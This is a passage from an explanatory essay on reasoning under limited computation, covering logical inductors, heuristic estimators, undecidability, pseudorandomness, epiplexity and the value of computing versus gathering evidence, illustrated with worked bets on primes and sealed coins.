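But nobody can observe it. A price of 10 cents on day 1,000 might belong to a claim about a digit of π or to a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can replace the prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary values and still have a logical inductor. Their example is a reasoner that gives every sentence a probability of zero on day 23. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the price on any particular day is informative.

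A second price can reveal more. Consider a program that searches through all possible proofs and stops if it finds a proof or a refutation of a given sentence. It stops exactly when the axioms settle the sentence, and Garrabrant and colleagues have theorems about how a logical inductor prices claims that programs will stop. Applied to this program, they imply the following:

- For an easily listed sequence of sentences that the axioms all settle, the price of "the search will stop" approaches $1. The inductor can price a digit of π at 10 cents while also being nearly certain that enough computing would reveal it.
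- For an easily listed sequence that the axioms leave entirely open, the price of "the search will stop within so many steps" approaches zero. This holds for any limit that a program can calculate, however fast the limit grows along the sequence.

This is the closest the theory comes to a reasoner that identifies which sort of ignorance it has. It works because all the sentences in a sequence are alike. If a sequence mixes settled and open sentences and no efficient rule sorts them, neither guarantee applies. A detective who doesn't know whether the clues single out one culprit may well be in that position.

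Even for the sequences it covers, the theory guarantees only that a price will eventually come within any chosen margin of the right value, with no useful bound on how many days that takes. The algorithm also wastes enormous amounts of computation and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Some of the limits would apply to any algorithm. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true but unprovable, its price will stay below $1 forever, no matter how many even numbers the inductor checks. The logicians Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computable method can approach certainty about all true claims of this kind as examples accumulate, while also leaving unproved sentences open and meeting a weak standard of consistency.

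### The no-expected-drift principle

A logical inductor's price today also approximately equals its current expected value for later prices. This is the *no-expected-drift principle*, or martingale property. The same rule applies to evidence, so if you know that tomorrow's news will make you more confident on average, you should be more confident already.

The same rule applies to thinking, as the test for 3 in the prime bet shows. The chance that the number is prime was 7.2% before the test, and a third of odd numbers fail it. If x is the probability after the number passes, then

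7.2% = (1/3 × 0%) + (2/3 × x),

which gives the 10.9% found earlier.

Someone who broke the rule would lose money to a trader who knew no more than they did. Suppose this person priced odd numbers near a trillion at 5 cents before the test and at 0 or 10.9 cents after it. A trader who bought before every test and sold afterwards would make an average profit of 2.2 cents per number, without doing any arithmetic beyond the test.

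Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger form of this self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned that its later price for a sentence would be above 95 cents, it would price it at no less than about 95 cents now. The exceptions involve paradoxical sentences that refer to the inductor's own prices.

The principle restricts the average change in a probability but not the size of the change, and the size distinguishes the prime from the coin. Before the test for 3, the reasoner should expect its probability to move by about 5 percentage points (the standard deviation), though it can't say in which direction. Someone who understands that the coin is in a sealed box should expect no movement from thinking about it. So a reasoner that can foresee how much its probabilities would move has a way to tell whether thinking is worthwhile. A reasoner that only avoids drift may not, because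 it could avoid drift by assigning 3.6% to every number forever.

A violation is also hard to spot from one example. The person who tests 999,983 squared sees their probability rise at each of the first 168 divisions. This steady rise breaks no rule, even though it looks like bias, because each division could have reduced the probability to zero. Finding real drift requires comparing earlier and later probabilities over many questions, as the Martingale Score does for language models.

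### Heuristic estimators

The arithmetic of the prime bet has a flaw that becomes obvious only at the end. Multiplying by p/(p − 1) for every prime p below a million gives a chance of about 89%, although by then the number is certainly prime. The rule assumes that each prime p divides exactly one in p of the remaining numbers, which is slightly wrong for larger primes.

Under the *presumption of independence*, someone who knows the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related should multiply them to estimate the probability that both occur. A good reasoner would use this rule as a default and drop it when a better argument came along. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether an algorithm could do this in general.

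They illustrate it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13. A random number up to N has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, and so does the number 2 above it. Multiplying these chances gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and further considerations raise that by about 30%. The estimate grows without limit as N increases, so there are probably infinitely many twin primes.

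But the same reasoning also assigns a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. This is false, because one number in each such pair is even, and 2 is the only even prime. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these estimates are uncertain for two reasons. One is chance, since there may happen to be more or fewer primes in some range than expected. The other is *defeasibility*, the possibility that someone will notice a connection that changes the whole estimate. The calculated probabilities cover only chance, so a system that reported them as its confidence would understate how much it might learn by thinking more.

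Christiano and colleagues hope for an algorithm called a *heuristic estimator*, which would take a quantity and a set of arguments and return a best guess based on them. Unlike a proof checker, which checks whether a proof of a claim is valid, it would also accept arguments that aren't proofs. It should never contradict a proof it has been given, it should estimate a sum by adding its estimates of the parts, and it should ignore repeated or irrelevant arguments. Christiano and colleagues list six such properties and knew of no estimator that had them all.

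They don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because that would be impossible. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid proof has made the guess worse.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, tried to add the no-expected-drift principle to the list. Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any digits are calculated, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Calculating the digit for √101, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

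They state the principle in two versions. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π.

- *Iterated estimation* says that G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π. An estimator that has seen only some of the arguments should guess that its estimate after seeing the rest will equal its present one. After the first square root, its guess about its next estimate should be 90.5.
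- *Error orthogonality* says that G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0 whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π. The error that remains after considering Π shouldn't be predictable from any estimate based on some of the same arguments.

To see why the second version is useful, suppose someone checks the last digit of each number near a trillion but still gives every number a 3.6% chance of being prime. Their estimates are on average 3.6 percentage points too low for odd numbers and 3.6 points too high for even ones, and they could tell which from the last digit. These errors average out to zero over all the numbers, so the estimates look unbiased unless odd and even numbers are checked separately.

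The paper describes both properties as appealing but hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation with a trick, by repeating its present estimate whenever it was asked to estimate its own later one. This wouldn't show whether it handles other questions well. The properties also concern only an estimator's estimates of its own output, so they don't help a designer decide what it should output for simple sums.

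Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a more concrete requirement, that errors average zero over a specified collection of problems. But they showed that, for one simple family of problems, finding a perfectly accurate linear combination of estimates is computationally intractable. For another family, involving a quantity called the permanent of a matrix, the accurate combination sometimes gave negative estimates for matrices with no negative entries, whose permanents can't be negative. The choice of collection was also arbitrary. They did not find a version of the principle that satisfied them.

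A heuristic estimator, unlike a logical inductor, is supposed to recognise a good argument the first time. A logical inductor wouldn't raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because it was shown the argument above. It would give weight to such arguments only after they had correctly predicted many other results. The main intended use of heuristic estimators is studying neural networks. If a network does something harmful once in a billion runs, a tester would need about a billion runs to see it, but an analysis of the network's structure might give a usable estimate of that rate much sooner.

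### From probabilities to choices

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't make decisions, and *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a comparable standard for agents that do. It starts with a choice between a certain 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. As with Savage's bet, the only advice that follows from the standard theory is to compute the digit, but someone who can't do that should obviously take the 0.6.

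Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has access to a set of *hypotheses*, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The standard makes two demands:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep trying its recommendations. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those trials fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

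Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known reward x or the 2^t-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. It is never wrong, so the agent can't go on estimating less than x. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, they average 0.5 in the trials of this hypothesis, so the agent can't go on estimating less than 0.49 either. The same argument works for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore rise to at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much on average, which means taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and x when it is above 0.5.

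Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents learn to value both truly random and pseudorandom bets at their average payoff. This is right for digits the agent cannot compute. If it can compute them, the same standard makes it treat them differently from coin tosses. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the next digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. A hypothesis that computes each digit can recommend the bet when the digit is 1 and the sure 0.6 when it is 0, and predict the reward exactly. The agent then has to match that hypothesis's average reward, which is 0.8 if half the digits are 1s. No hypothesis can do this with coin tosses, so the agent earns 0.6.

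The agent learns this difference from results over many rounds, so the theory guarantees nothing about the first round or the thousandth. It also doesn't determine how best to spend ten hours of computing on a single problem or what odds to give on Goldbach's conjecture, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could.

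## Proofs that some cases cannot be told apart

A logical inductor can learn to separate sentences that the axioms settle from those they leave open when the sentences come in sequences that an efficient rule can sort. But Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program, however slow, can sort all mathematical sentences this way. Cryptographers also design programs whose output is entirely determined by a short secret, yet nobody seems able to tell that output from coin flips in any reasonable time.

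### No program can sort every sentence

Suppose a program, the Sorter, took any sentence of arithmetic and always finished with the right label: "settled" if the axioms prove or refute the sentence, "open" if they do neither. If the axioms are consistent and prove nothing false about which programs stop, the existence of the Sorter leads to a contradiction.

1. The Sorter would provide a test for provability. If it labels a sentence "open", the sentence has no proof. If it labels the sentence "settled", one can go through all possible proofs in order of length until a proof or a refutation turns up, as one of them must. A refutation means that there is no proof, because the axioms are consistent.
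2. A test for provability would provide a test for whether any program stops. Take the sentence "program i stops on input j". If the program stops, a record of its steps proves the sentence. If it runs forever, the sentence is false and the axioms don't prove it. So the sentence is provable exactly when the program stops.
3. Call this stopping test H, and use it to build a program S. Given a number x, S applies H to program x running on input x. If H predicts that the program will stop, S runs forever. If H predicts that it will run forever, S stops.
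4. S is itself a program, so it has a number. Run S on that number. If H predicts that S will stop, S runs forever, and if H predicts that S will run forever, S stops. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist, and neither can the Sorter.

David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a test of this kind in 1928, calling it the *Entscheidungsproblem* ("decision problem"). The program S comes from Theorem of the Day's *The Insolvability of the Entscheidungsproblem*. Turing took a slightly different route, starting from the question of whether a program ever prints a particular symbol, according to *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024).

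A program can do half of the Sorter's job. If it searches through all possible proofs, it will eventually identify every settled sentence by finding a proof or a refutation. It can never identify an open sentence this way, because there might always be a longer proof it hasn't checked. Another program could label every sentence "open" at first and change the label to "settled" when it finds a proof or a refutation. It would change each label at most once, and every label would eventually be correct, but nobody could tell whether a given "open" label was final.

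Mathematicians sometimes prove that a set of axioms leaves a particular sentence open. Bjorn Poonen's survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis, so further searching for a proof from those axioms would be futile.

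That proviso is needed because inconsistent axioms prove every sentence, so showing that even one sentence has no proof also shows that the axioms are consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a broad class of consistent theories, including ZFC, can't prove their own consistency. A reasoner that accepts only what ZFC proves therefore can't establish that any question is open in ZFC without assuming something more. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) applies Gödel's theorem to a problem from quantum physics.

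Whether a sentence has a proof or a refutation becomes decidable once their length is limited. If the limit is a million characters, a program can in principle find the answer by trying every text up to that length, but no computer could finish the search. Whether a real reasoner can settle such a question therefore depends on how much it can compute in the time it has.

### Strings that pass for coin flips

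A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a longer string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. To make this exact, let D be a test that reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. Its *advantage* against a generator G is

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|,

where s is a random seed of k bits and u is a string of real coin flips as long as G's output. The generator is pseudorandom if, for every test that runs in polynomial time (within some fixed power of k), the advantage eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such fraction as the seeds get longer. The output and the coin flips are then *computationally indistinguishable*. An equivalent condition is that no fast program can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably more than half the time.

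Suppose a reasoner receives a string that is equally likely to come from the generator or from a coin, and has to determine which. If it answers "generator" with probability a for generated strings and b for coin flips, it is right with probability

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

But the reasoner's procedure is itself a test, so a − b can't exceed that test's advantage. If the procedure is fast, the reasoner is right about half the time, as it would be by guessing.

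A generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The number of possible million-bit strings has 301,030 digits. For an observer who knows the generator but not the seed, the output holds at most 128 bits of information in Shannon's sense.

An observer with unlimited time could read the first 256 bits and try every seed. With a good generator, almost certainly only one seed would fit, and the observer could use it to compute the other 999,744 bits. The observer would then need no more evidence to predict them. But at a trillion seeds a second, the search would take about 10¹⁹ years, some 800 million times the age of the universe. An observer who can't complete it has to give each new bit a 50% chance of being 1, and gets the same Brier score of 0.25 as the person betting on coins in boxes.

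Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are fast to compute but which no fast program can reverse for more than a negligible share of random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems hard. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. The formal definition concerns what happens as seeds grow longer, so it guarantees nothing about a fixed length such as 128 bits. People trust a particular generator because many have tried to break it and failed.

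A computation can be easier than the people relying on its difficulty believe. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that tests of unreleased models had revealed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. The flaws are mathematical, and the companies say they "have always existed". They don't affect the newer post-quantum standards or show that one-way functions are impossible.

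### Randomness for an observer with limited time

Shannon's measure gives 128 bits for a string that any practical observer would need a million bits to encode. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026) instead proposes a measure that depends on how much time the observer has.

It starts from a way of sending data in two parts. The sender first transmits a program that assigns a probability to every possible string, then uses those probabilities to encode the actual string. A string with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so one with probability 1/8 takes three. A more elaborate program takes longer to send but may shorten the second part. The best program P* is the one that minimises

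|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the possible data X. Statisticians have long used two-part codes like this to choose between models. Finzi and colleagues add that P must run within a time limit T, and give each part of the resulting code a name:

- *Time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is what remains unpredictable for an observer with that much time.
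- *Epiplexity*, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the amount of structure that the observer can extract.

A million coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has almost no time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom string scores about the same as coin flips. If a program encodes a string of n bits in n − t bits or fewer, it must give that string a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻ᵗ. Probabilities add up to 1, so the program can do this for at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings, which is one in 2ᵗ of all n-bit strings. A string of coin flips therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being shortened by 10 bits or more. Checking whether a fast program saves t bits is itself a fast test, so pseudorandom strings can pass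 it only negligibly more often than coin flips do. Summed over every t, these bounds limit the average saving to about one bit.

For the million-bit string, the average cost in bits depends on the observer as follows.

| Observer | Generated string | Real coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Has the generator and the seed | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Has the generator and unlimited time | 128 | 1,000,000 |
| Has the generator and an ordinary computer | About 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

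Whether a string is random in this sense depends on the observer as well as the string. The gap between time-bounded entropy and Shannon entropy, 999,872 bits here, is a reasonable measure of compute-limited ignorance, but calculating it requires knowing that a generator produced the string. An observer with an ordinary computer who doesn't know how the string was produced finds a million bits of apparent randomness in both cases.

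### What changes with more time

A longer time limit can never make the best two-part code longer, since every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. The split between the two parts is less predictable. Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to rise and time-bounded entropy to fall in typical machine learning, because larger networks trained on more data find more patterns. Based on published estimates of how language models improve, ten times as much compute would raise epiplexity by about 55% and cut the entropy above its floor by about 15%, while compute is scarce. The floor is a fitted constant, and we can't tell from the fit whether it comes from real chance or from computations that are too hard for such networks.

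For pseudorandom strings, by contrast, more time makes practically no difference until the observer can search a sizeable share of the seeds. The entropy then falls from a million bits towards 128.

Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, and looked for the shortest two-part code at each computing budget. They estimated a network's description length from its training in two ways. The cruder method measures the area between the curve of prediction errors and its final level. It typically gives a figure several times larger than the stricter method, though the two mostly agree on how data sets compare. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method naturally gives a signal that takes little compute and could guide a network during training.

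Their clearest experiments use cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later, which the starting row and the rule completely determine.

- Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the networks soon predicted almost perfectly, and both measures were low.
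- Under rule 30, they made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero.
- Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, with moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

The rule 30 result is much weaker than the cryptographic results it resembles. Running the rule takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which an ordinary program can do almost instantly. The output was random only for networks of that size that had to produce the final row without writing out the intermediate rows. Other networks in the same work learned to run rule 30 forward for four or eight steps.

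Writing down intermediate rows did help with rule 54. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly with networks that first produced every fourth row in between. At small budgets the direct networks did better, apparently by learning how patterns move across the row and collide. Above a certain budget the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them, and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the networks had learned the short exact rule. The researchers compare producing the intermediate rows to a language model writing out its reasoning.

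In another experiment, the networks were given a row of 32 cells with up to five hidden, and had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30. Their average loss fell to exactly one bit per hidden cell, but the computing needed to reach this grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. That is what one would expect if the networks tried every combination of values for the hidden cells, of which there are 32 for five cells.

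This experiment separates the two kinds of ignorance. The evidence missing from the hidden cells sets a floor on the loss, and any loss above that floor comes from computation the network hasn't yet learned to do. But the researchers knew where the floor was because they had hidden the cells themselves. If a half-trained network has a loss of nine bits, we can't tell from that number whether five of those bits or none will remain after further training.

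Nobody knows how much of the information in natural data is truly random. At a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games, while over 99% of the information in a set of small images counted as random. Some of that information may be chance variation in the pixels, and some may be structure that networks of up to 160 million parameters couldn't find. The measurements also depend on the order of the data. Given enough compute, the same chess games had higher entropy and higher epiplexity when the final board came before the moves, since the networks then had to work backwards from the board to the moves.

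### How far the barriers reach

Neither barrier rules out a program that sorts most questions correctly, because the Sorter had to label every sentence and never make a mistake. A program could avoid all mistakes by labeling every question about whether a number is prime "settled", labeling the continuum hypothesis "open" and declining to label anything else. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a paper on quantum physics, also notes that only a problem with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. Ten sentences, for example, can be given the two labels in 1,024 ways, and some program prints the right list, even if nobody knows which program it is.

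Pseudorandomness is a stronger limit, because it rules out doing well even on average. But it applies to the output of special generators, and most questions don't come from one. For example, whether a number near a trillion is prime looks random to someone who hasn't tried dividing it, but a laptop can settle it at once.

For ordinary questions, failing to find an answer is some evidence that the information doesn't contain one. Suppose a reasoner's information determines the answers to half the questions it meets, and the reasoner can find 80% of those answers in an hour. Out of 100 questions, 60 will still be unanswered after an hour, and the information determines the answers to only 10 of these. An hour's failure therefore lowers the chance that the information determines the answer from 50% to about 17%. With the generator and the coin, the reasoner learns practically nothing from an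 hour's failure. It would have failed to find a pattern either way, so the chance stays at 50%.

A label on the box would help where the hour of analysis didn't. If a trustworthy person says that the string came from the generator, the observer who has read 256 bits knows that the rest follow from them, but still can't predict the next bit better than chance. So a reasoner can know from the source of a question, without learning anything from its own attempts at an answer, that its ignorance is compute-limited, even if it can't reduce that ignorance. The label is also evidence about the world, and could be false.

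Information about the source sometimes helps with the answer too. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a model that learns about market crises from a simulator. The model normally has to discover the regularities from the simulated prices, but it can have much less to learn if it is given the simulator's code. A pseudorandom generator's code doesn't help an observer predict the output without the seed, but an observer who was also given the 128-bit seed would not have to search for it.

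Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on predicting the murderer's name at the end of a mystery novel. The model has to work out the name from the clues, although the author may have just picked a murderer and written the story around that choice. Unlike a detective on a real case, a reader who reaches the last chapter without a suspect can fairly assume that they missed something, because they know that mystery authors are supposed to provide enough clues.

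## Deciding whether to compute, to look or to stop

A reasoner without an answer can think longer, gather more information, or act on what it has. The right choice depends on which kind of ignorance it has. A small bet shows how much it can lose by choosing wrongly.

### One bet, two kinds of ignorance

Suppose a bet pays 10 for a correct yes-or-no answer and nothing for a wrong one. The reasoner gives each answer a 50% chance, so betting immediately is worth 5 on average.

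In one version of the bet, the question is mathematical. An hour of computing costs 1 and has a 60% chance of settling it, which would pay 10. If the computing doesn't settle it, the reasoner can still make a guess worth 5. The average payoff after computing is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. That is 3 more than guessing right away, so computing is worth 2 after subtracting its cost.

In the other version, the question is whether a coin in a sealed box shows heads. The hour of computing still costs 1 but can't settle anything, so it is worth −1. Opening the box costs 2 and raises the average payoff from 5 to 10, so looking is worth 3. (The box contains nothing relevant to the mathematical question.)

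| Question | Value of computing | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 2 | −2 |
| Sealed coin | −1 | 3 |

Suppose the reasoner doesn't know which of the two questions it faces, and gives the mathematical one a probability of q. Computing adds 3 if the question is mathematical and subtracts 1 either way, so its expected value is 3q − 1, which is positive when q is above one third. Looking has an expected value of 5(1 − q) − 2, which is positive when q is below three fifths.

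Between those limits, computing and opening the box are both worth trying, one after the other. At q = ½, computing for an hour first and opening the box only if that fails is worth 1.6, while the reverse order is worth 1.5. A reasoner that knew from the start which kind of question it had would gain 2 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2.5. With these values, telling the two kinds of ignorance apart is therefore worth 0.9 more than computing first.

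### Good's theorem

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, the average payoff measured by how much the person values it. Expected utility rises if there is any chance that the information will change the decision for the better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had the result earlier in an unpublished note and Hosiasson came close to it in 1931.

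The proof is short. Let g(k, j) be the probability of seeing result k, multiplied by the expected utility of act j once one has seen it. Someone who doesn't look must choose a single act for all the results, and someone who looks can choose a different act for each. The theorem compares the two:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

The left side can't be smaller, because a person who has looked can always choose the act they would have chosen without looking. With the coin, betting on heads without looking earns 5 from the heads case and 0 from the tails case. Looking first earns 5 from each, for a total of 10.

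Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the proof's assumptions. Gathering the information must not spoil the thing being checked, as lighting a match to see whether it is dry would. The person must also expect to update correctly and then pick the best act.

Skyrms extends the theorem to cases where the person only thinks and gets no new evidence. The person must then trust their own future opinion, much as a logical inductor trusts its later prices. It isn't enough for their opinion to stay the same on average. If an hour of muddled thought moves someone from 50% to either 0% or 100% at random, their confidence doesn't drift on average, but their bets are no better. The benefit of thinking therefore depends on how well the person reasons, whereas opening the box helps anyone who can read a coin.

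The theorem also depends on the theory of choice, and it fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what the act is a sign of. Skyrms illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if a good predictor expected the player to take the opaque box alone. The player may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential decision theorist would presumably decline to look, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty.

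### What a computation is worth

Thinking uses time and other resources, so it is not always worth doing. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea of choosing computations by their expected benefit to Matheson and Good, who arrived at it independently in 1968. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for an agent that optimally solves the problem of which computations to do before acting. Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a theory of how a program should control its own reasoning.

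They define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing that computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates this definition for an agent that can either run another computation or stop and act on its current beliefs. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a simpler version for a single step:

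VOC(s) = E[V(s′) − V(s) | s] − κ.

Here s is the reasoner's current state, s′ is its state after one more step of computing, V is the expected payoff of the best act available in a state, and κ is the payoff lost by taking the step. The formula gives 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 for the mathematical question and 5 − 5 − 1 = −1 for the coin.

*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, Liu's (1999) summary of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two reasons not to compute. Either the time required outweighs the gain, or the computation can't make a difference. The first applies to Savage's bet on a remote digit of π and the second to the coin. Both make the value of computing negative, so the reasoner can't tell from that value alone whether to wait for faster computing or go and open a box.

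Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. Perfect information would raise the payoff of the bet from 5 to 10, so if each computation costs 1, the limit is five. The value of perfect information depends only on the stakes and the present odds, so the limit is also five for the coin, where the best policy computes nothing.

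An individual run can exceed the limit. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The reasoner can simulate the uncertain option with little computation. Whenever its simulated successes and failures are equal in number, its beliefs are the same as at the start, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again. An unlucky reasoner can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth without ever making a mistake.

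Information can also be valuable only because it saves computing. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe a safe with a 40-digit binary combination that contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Knowing the number is worth $1,000,000. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination reduces the combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, and most people would pay for that. Yet by the usual calculation those digits are worth nothing, because every secret number remains as likely as before. Similarly, a hint that raised the chance of settling the mathematical question from 60% to 100% would be worth 2, though it would not contain the answer.

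Reading evidence also takes computation. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent guesses a hidden bit from a series of signals that each lean towards the truth, and loses a little utility for each signal it absorbs. After a certain number, the next signal would improve the guess too little to make up for that loss, so the agent ignores the rest and sticks with its first impressions. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the agent receives the later signals without any loss but would lose utility by using them.

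### Reading a stopping point off a performance profile

An *anytime algorithm* gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped, and the answer tends to improve the longer it runs. Trial division is an example if it reports its current probability that the number being tested is prime. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988, when Eric Horvitz was working on similar methods.

*Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) treats choosing when to stop computing as a problem in decision theory. A *performance profile* plots the expected quality of an answer against the amount of computation. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to use these profiles when a system combines several anytime algorithms.

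Suppose the mathematical question allows up to three hours of computing, with this profile:

| Hours | Chance of having settled it | Average payoff | Gain from the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | – |
| 1 | 60% | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 75% | 8.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 79% | 8.95 | 0.2 |

If gains keep shrinking, the rule is to stop when the next hour would gain less than it costs. That means buying one hour at a price of 1 per hour, or two hours at 0.5. If the bet paid 100, every gain would be ten times larger, and all three hours would be worth buying at 1 each.

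This rule fixes the stopping time in advance, but a reasoner that can check its progress does better. If the question is still open after the first hour, the second has a 15 in 40 chance of settling it, which is worth 1.875, more than the 1 deducted for the hour. The third hour has only a 4 in 25 chance, worth 0.8, so the reasoner should stop after the second. Checking raises the value of the whole plan from 2 to 2.35. Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) showed that whether such monitoring is worthwhile depends on how much the algorithm's performance varies, how accurately the monitor can assess the current answer, and how much value the monitoring itself uses up.

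A flat profile is harder to interpret, because a slow computation can look like a coin. The coin's profile stays at 5 forever, but a computation that produces nothing until it gives the full answer in the 20th hour is also flat for 19 hours, much as a search through the seeds of a pseudorandom generator would be. When the bet pays 10, mistaking one for the other doesn't affect the decision to stop, because the answer would add only 5 and the twenty hours would cost 20. When it pays 100, the answer adds 50, so someone who mistakes the slow computation for a coin gives up a net gain of 30. The higher the stakes, the less a reasoner should treat a short flat stretch as a reason to stop.

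Profiles usually describe a class of problems, so they may not describe a particular question in it. If half the questions in a class are mathematical and half are about coin tosses, the average payoff rises from 5 to 6.5 in the first hour, though it doesn't rise at all for the coin tosses. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes measuring the profile for one model on one question by assigning reasoning budgets at random and recording how often the model is right at each. These measurements can't rule out a breakthrough at a budget larger than any tested.

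When evidence arrives over time, waiting for more of it leaves less time to compute. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, gives a made-up example of a system that must answer a question about four blocks of text. The blocks arrive one second apart, the input ends at 4 seconds, and the answer is due at 4.5 seconds.

The system can answer at 4.25 seconds if the question comes first, because it can tally the relevant facts as they arrive. If the question comes last, the same tally isn't ready until 5.25 seconds. The system could still answer at 4.25 seconds by indexing every block for any possible question, but this takes 3.25 seconds of processing instead of 1.25. Guessing the question early takes less processing than indexing, but meets the deadline only if the guess is right. The best choice depends on the processing budget and on what the system expects to learn.

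### One step at a time, and the regress

The single-step formula is least useful for telling the two kinds of ignorance apart when a computation produces an answer only at the end. Suppose the hour of computing is split into two half-hours, each of which subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, and the first never produces an answer by itself. The formula values the first half-hour at −0.5, so a reasoner that follows it stops at once and misses a gain of 2. It gives the same value to half an hour of computing about the coin.

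Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy computes whenever the one-step rule does. The rule is therefore reliable when it favors computing, but less so when it favors stopping, because it often stops too early.

The rule can still work well in practice. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the single-step assumption "untenable in general". Yet their Othello program, which used the assumption to guide its search, soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

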